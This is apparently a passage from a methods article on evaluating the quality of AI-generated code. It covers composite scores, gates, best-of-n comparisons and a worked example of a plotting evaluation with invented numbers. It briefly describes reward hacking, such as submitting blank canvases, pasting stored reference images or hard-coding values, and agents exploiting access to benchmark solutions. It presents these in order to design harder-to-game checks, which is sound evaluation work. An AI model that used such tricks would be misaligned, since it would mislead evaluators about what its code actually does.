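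Rewards based on rendered images have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues' survey of image-to-code generation describes reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task, as the "central obstacle" for systems trained by reinforcement learning. One response is a renderability gate, which requires the code to produce a picture. An empty white canvas would pass a simple gate, and it had a better PSNR than the correct bar chart drawn in orange. A script that pasted a stored copy of the reference picture would get a perfect score on every image measure without plotting any data.

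### What 628 studies measured

Kadam's October 2026 review covers 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the records and extracted the data, and Kadam checked its decisions. A second person, who did not know the model's answers, agreed with 80% of a sample of its full-text decisions. Kadam could not obtain the full text of 687 of the 1,777 reports sought, so the review probably misses some relevant work.

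Most of the studies measured correctness (526 of 628), but only 70 measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. A technique that makes code more secure could therefore also make it much harder to read without anyone noticing. The studies reported 561 improvements in the targeted quality. Correctness also improved in 257 of these cases. It was unchanged, mixed or worse in 143, and the studies did not report it in the other 161.

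Many techniques also call the model several times, while the baseline is a single answer. A fair comparison gives the baseline the same number of calls, which can be used for best-of-n sampling, where the model generates several programs and one is chosen.

### Comparing techniques at equal compute

Kadam tested ten techniques, including best-of-n, on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models, with 1, 4, 8 or 16 calls per task. Best-of-n discarded programs that failed the example tests in the prompt. It then kept the remaining program with the lowest severity-weighted count of findings from Pylint and two security tools.

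The fairest test uses measures that were not used to make this choice. Kadam used four: Cognitive Complexity, a model judge's score and two security benchmarks that run the code. The study compared best-of-four with five other approaches: asking for quality in the prompt, planning first, having the model criticise its own code, adding a reviewer agent, and retrieving style guides and secure examples. Four models and four measures gave 16 comparisons per approach, and best-of-four matched or beat each approach in 13 to 16 of them. Over all 80 comparisons, best-of-four was clearly better in 33, statistically indistinguishable in 37 and clearly worse in 10.

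Kadam also tested an analyser loop, which sends up to three findings per round back to the model. The loop keeps a revision only if the example tests still pass and the number of findings falls.

| | Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines** | | | | |
| Single answer | 21.4 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 20.7 |
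| Analyser loop, four calls | 7.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| **Judge's score, 1 to 5** | | | | |
| Single answer | 4.30 | 3.55 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Best of four | 4.73 | 3.92 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Analyser loop, four calls | 4.53 | 3.75 | 3.94 | 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many findings as best-of-four, but the judge rated its code lower on all four models. The judge still rated the loop's code higher than a single answer on three of the four. The loop therefore seems to have improved the code somewhat, but much less than the number of findings suggests, and less than using the same calls for sampling did.

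Human raters scored the loop's code 0.14 points below best-of-four, with a margin of error of about 0.26, so their ratings neither confirm nor rule out the judge's verdict. The raters were Kadam and colleagues from the same company. The findings and judge scores also include programs that don't work, so broken but simple programs may have affected them.

Best-of-n also selects on an imperfect score, so drawing more samples can make its choices worse. On both Gemma models, the share of chosen programs that passed HumanEval+'s hidden tests fell as the number of samples increased.

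### One technique in 66

In a broader test, Kadam ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 improved every measure of the quality they targeted compared with a single answer. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls per task, only CodeChain was clearly better on its main measure, while 22 techniques were clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. Even if no technique were really better than best-of-n, about 66 × 0.025 = 1.7 would appear clearly better by chance, so CodeChain's result is weak evidence that it is.

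The comparison put some techniques at a disadvantage. Many used only one or two calls. The 15 that aimed at readability were judged mainly by Pylint score, which favored best-of-n because it chose its programs partly by their Pylint findings. Kadam corrected for the difference in calls by comparing each family of techniques with a best-of-n run that used similar compute. The number of techniques that beat best-of-n on every target measure then rose only from 16 to 19, and these counts ignore the margin of error. The techniques seem to improve code, but few have been shown to improve it more than best-of-n does.

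The security results show the value of an independent measure. Of 29 security techniques, 23 produced code with fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that both worked and passed the security tests.

### Weighted sums, geometric means and gates

An evaluator with several scores has to decide whether and how to combine them. A weighted sum is the usual choice. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A gate rejects any program that fails an essential check, whatever its other scores.

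Program A (the correct bar chart in orange) and Program B (the one with the wrong error bars) show how much this choice matters. The table's image score is PSNR on FigCodeBench's scale from 0 to 1.

| | Weight | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Error-bar lengths correct | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Tree similarity | 20% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Image score | 40% | 0.66 | 0.92 |
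| Weighted sum | | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Geometric mean | | 0.83 | 0 |
| Gate on error-bar lengths | | accepted | rejected |

The weighted sum ranks the wrong chart first. Moving 10 points of weight from the image score to the error-bar check corrects the order, but Program B still scores 0.77, which looks fairly good.

The geometric mean works here only because one score is exactly 0. If the check gave Program B half credit for having error bars of some kind, its geometric mean would be 0.89 and it would again beat Program A. The gate gives the right answer with any weights, because a matching colour can't make up for the data error.

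A gate can also reject good work, as the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified do. If each of five independent gates wrongly rejects 5% of good programs, together they reject 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). Gates should therefore be few and cover only faults that make the work unusable. An evaluator should try each gate on several valid solutions before using it. Readability, style and image similarity are better reported as separate scores.

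### Three composite scores

Chen and colleagues also include a gate in FigCodeBench's Figure–Code Fidelity, the image score adjusted for code length. Any script that doesn't produce a valid figure scores 0. Both bar-chart programs pass because the gate doesn't check the data. The length penalty then favours Program B. The reference has 91 tokens, counted as for BLEU. Program A's loop brings it to 103, so it loses 12% of its score, while Program B has 84 and loses nothing.

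Qwen2.5-VL-72B came first on this score in both R and LaTeX, although the model jury ranked its LaTeX pictures seventh. It led in LaTeX partly because of brevity and partly because it had the best LPIPS there. A reader can't tell from the combined score alone how much each part contributed.

*Beyond Pass@k* introduces the Human-Centric Composite Score, which combines readability, adherence to a developer's style and ease of review. The score comes with 1,800 tasks and annotations from 120 developers. Its correlation with pass@1 across six model families was 0.92, so it may add little to pass@1 for ranking models. But with only six data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.99.

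Training on preferences derived from the score raised the score by 16 points and lowered pass@1 by one percentage point. The rise alone is weak evidence of better code, because the score was the target. The human study is more convincing. Reviewers took 28% less time on code optimised for the score, and their defect detection rate was 15 percentage points higher. Neither measure is part of the score, though both are close to the "ease of review" it is meant to capture.

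Since FrontierCode gives 0 to any patch that fails a blocker, its average score is

score = share of patches that pass × average score of the patches that pass

A model that passes 50% of the time with an average of 0.90 and one that passes 90% of the time with an average of 0.50 both score 45%. The first writes good code but often fails, while the second usually writes acceptable code that needs polishing. Lu and colleagues publish the pass rate next to the score, so readers can tell the two apart. In Kadam's runs of leading models, quality penalties lowered FrontierCode scores by only 1 to 8 points, so the blockers seem to determine most of the score.

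Rubrics without blockers can hide a serious fault. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) gives each criterion a weight of 1 ("nice"), 2 ("valuable") or 3 ("must"). A rubric with three "must" items, four "valuable" items and three "nice" items totals 20 points. If the evaluator just adds up the weights, a patch that fails only one "must" item gets 17 points, or 85%, while a patch that fails only two "valuable" items gets 16 points, or 80%.

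*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) separates functional results from quality and scores each quality dimension as 0 (blocks a merge), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (clearly good). Averaging these scores can rank code with a merge-blocking flaw above code that is acceptable on every dimension. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0 average 1.5, while four scores of 1 average 1, so it is better to count the zeros first.

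### Making the checks harder to game

Some gaming is possible only because the agent can access the solution. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents that exploited such access, and a repaired version of the benchmark that hides the project's history and restricts network access. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a similar rule that gives a run on the FrontierCode benchmark a score of 0 if the agent consulted sources that contain the solution.

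The checks themselves also have gaps. For each FrontierCode task, the author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the checks wrongly reject it. Cognition's agent Devin also looks for ways to cheat. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality and confirms that their scores are spread over the scale. An evaluator with less time could still do the first two steps. For plots, a blank canvas and a script with hard-coded values are obvious wrong solutions to try.

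The checks should also be final before anyone sees the results. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* freezes its criteria before scoring any solution, including the reference, and takes a project's conventions from its existing code and rules rather than from the reference solution. Otherwise, the rubric could turn the reference author's personal habits into requirements.

### An evaluation of 200 plotting tasks

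The following example uses invented numbers. A team wants to know how well a model writes plotting scripts. It prepares 200 tasks, each with a data file, a reference script and a prompt that states the colours, the size and the kind of error bar. The model writes one script per task.

1. **Run the tests.** The team runs every script in the same environment, with the reference scripts out of reach. Twelve scripts produce no figure and 14 others fail a test, so 174 pass and pass@1 is 87%.
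2. **Record static metrics.** The 174 scripts have 5,220 lines and 870 Pylint findings, or 5.0 per script and 16.7 per 100 lines. The reference scripts for the same tasks have 4.3 per script and 17.9 per 100 lines. The generated code is worse by the first measure and better by the second because it is longer. The team records Radon's and SonarQube's results separately and doesn't reject any script on these numbers.
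3. **Check the plotted values.** Of the 174 scripts, 148 have the right values and 16 have wrong ones. For the other 10, the checker can't find all the elements.
4. **Score the images.** The team calculates SSIM and LPIPS for the 148 charts, and for an empty canvas as a comparison.
5. **Run a calibrated judge.** The judge answers specific questions, such as whether the legend hides any data. It flags 14 of the 148 charts. It passes another 4 whose image scores are no better than the empty canvas's. These 18 are disagreements between measures, and the remaining 130 scripts have passed every check.
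6. **Ask experts.** The experts review all 58 scripts that produced a figure but failed a check or caused a disagreement, along with a random 50 of the 130 accepted ones. The team mixes the two groups so that the experts don't know which scripts passed.

| Group | Scripts | Reviewed | Found bad | Estimated bad in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 12 | 0 | – | 12 |
| Failed a test | 14 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
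| Wrong plotted values | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Elements not found | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Measures disagree | 18 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| Accepted by every measure | 130 | 50 | 4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 200 | 108 | 42 | 60.4 |

The last group is the most important, because it shows what the automatic measures missed. Four bad scripts in a sample of 50 is 8%, which suggests about 10.4 among all 130. The estimated share of bad work that the measures missed is

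10.4 / 60.4 = 17%

To calculate the interval, the team works out which totals of bad scripts among the 130 are compatible with finding four in the sample. If there were 4 bad scripts, the chance of drawing all of them would be 2%. If there were 23, the chance of drawing four or fewer would also be about 2%. Excluding totals that give less than a 2.5% chance of drawing four or more, or of drawing four or fewer, leaves 5 to 22. The share missed is therefore between 5/55 and 22/72, or 9% to 31%.

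The team can now also correct the pass rate. An estimated 139.6 of the 200 scripts are good, or 70% (interval 64% to 73%), well below the 87% from the tests. The interval covers only these 200 scripts. Generalizing to similar tasks adds a standard error of about 3 points for the choice of tasks.

The calculation has to keep the random sample separate from the disagreements, because the reviewed scripts include every suspicious one but fewer than half of the accepted ones. Of the 108 reviewed scripts, 42 (39%) were bad, while the estimate for all 188 scripts that produced a figure is 26%.

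Even if the experts had found nothing wrong with the 50 scripts, by the same rule up to 7 of the 130 could still be bad. The calculation treats the experts as always right, unless the team adds control scripts and corrects for the experts' errors.

The sample must be random, and the scores must not influence it. Kadam drew 440 outputs for human rating, 110 from each model, before looking at any automatic score. In the plotting example, the team needs the results to form the groups, but a random-number generator should choose the 50 scripts.

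### A held-out measure

The team should hide at least one measure from everyone who writes prompts, trains the model or selects its output. For plotting scripts, a good choice is to run each task's script on a second data file with different values and a different number of measurements. This takes little compute and catches hard-coded numbers.

Suppose the team then adds an analyser loop, and Pylint findings fall from 5.0 to 1.8 per script. The number of scripts that plot the right values on the second data file rises only from 150 to 151, because 9 improved and 8 got worse. The loop has clearly reduced the findings, but there is no sign that it made the scripts more reliable. If the loop uses four calls per task, the team should also compare it with the best of four ordinary answers.

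Once a team uses a held-out measure to choose between versions, that measure is no longer independent, and the team needs new data files for the next comparison.

### What to report

Other people can interpret the results only if they know how the team produced them. A full report includes:

- the model versions, the number of calls and tokens per task, and every measure that the model or the selection step could use
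- the pass rate and the number of scripts that produced no figure
- static metrics for each tool and version, per script and per 100 lines, for all scripts and for working ones, with the same numbers for human code
- the number of scripts with right values, wrong values and elements not found
- image scores with and without failed scripts, next to the score of an empty canvas
- the judge's model and prompt, its detection rate for serious errors and its rate of false alarms
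- the experts' results for each group, how often they agreed, and the interval for missed faults
- the held-out result

If readers need one headline number, the share of good scripts after expert correction is the best choice. In the example, this is 70%, reported with its interval of 64% to 73%.
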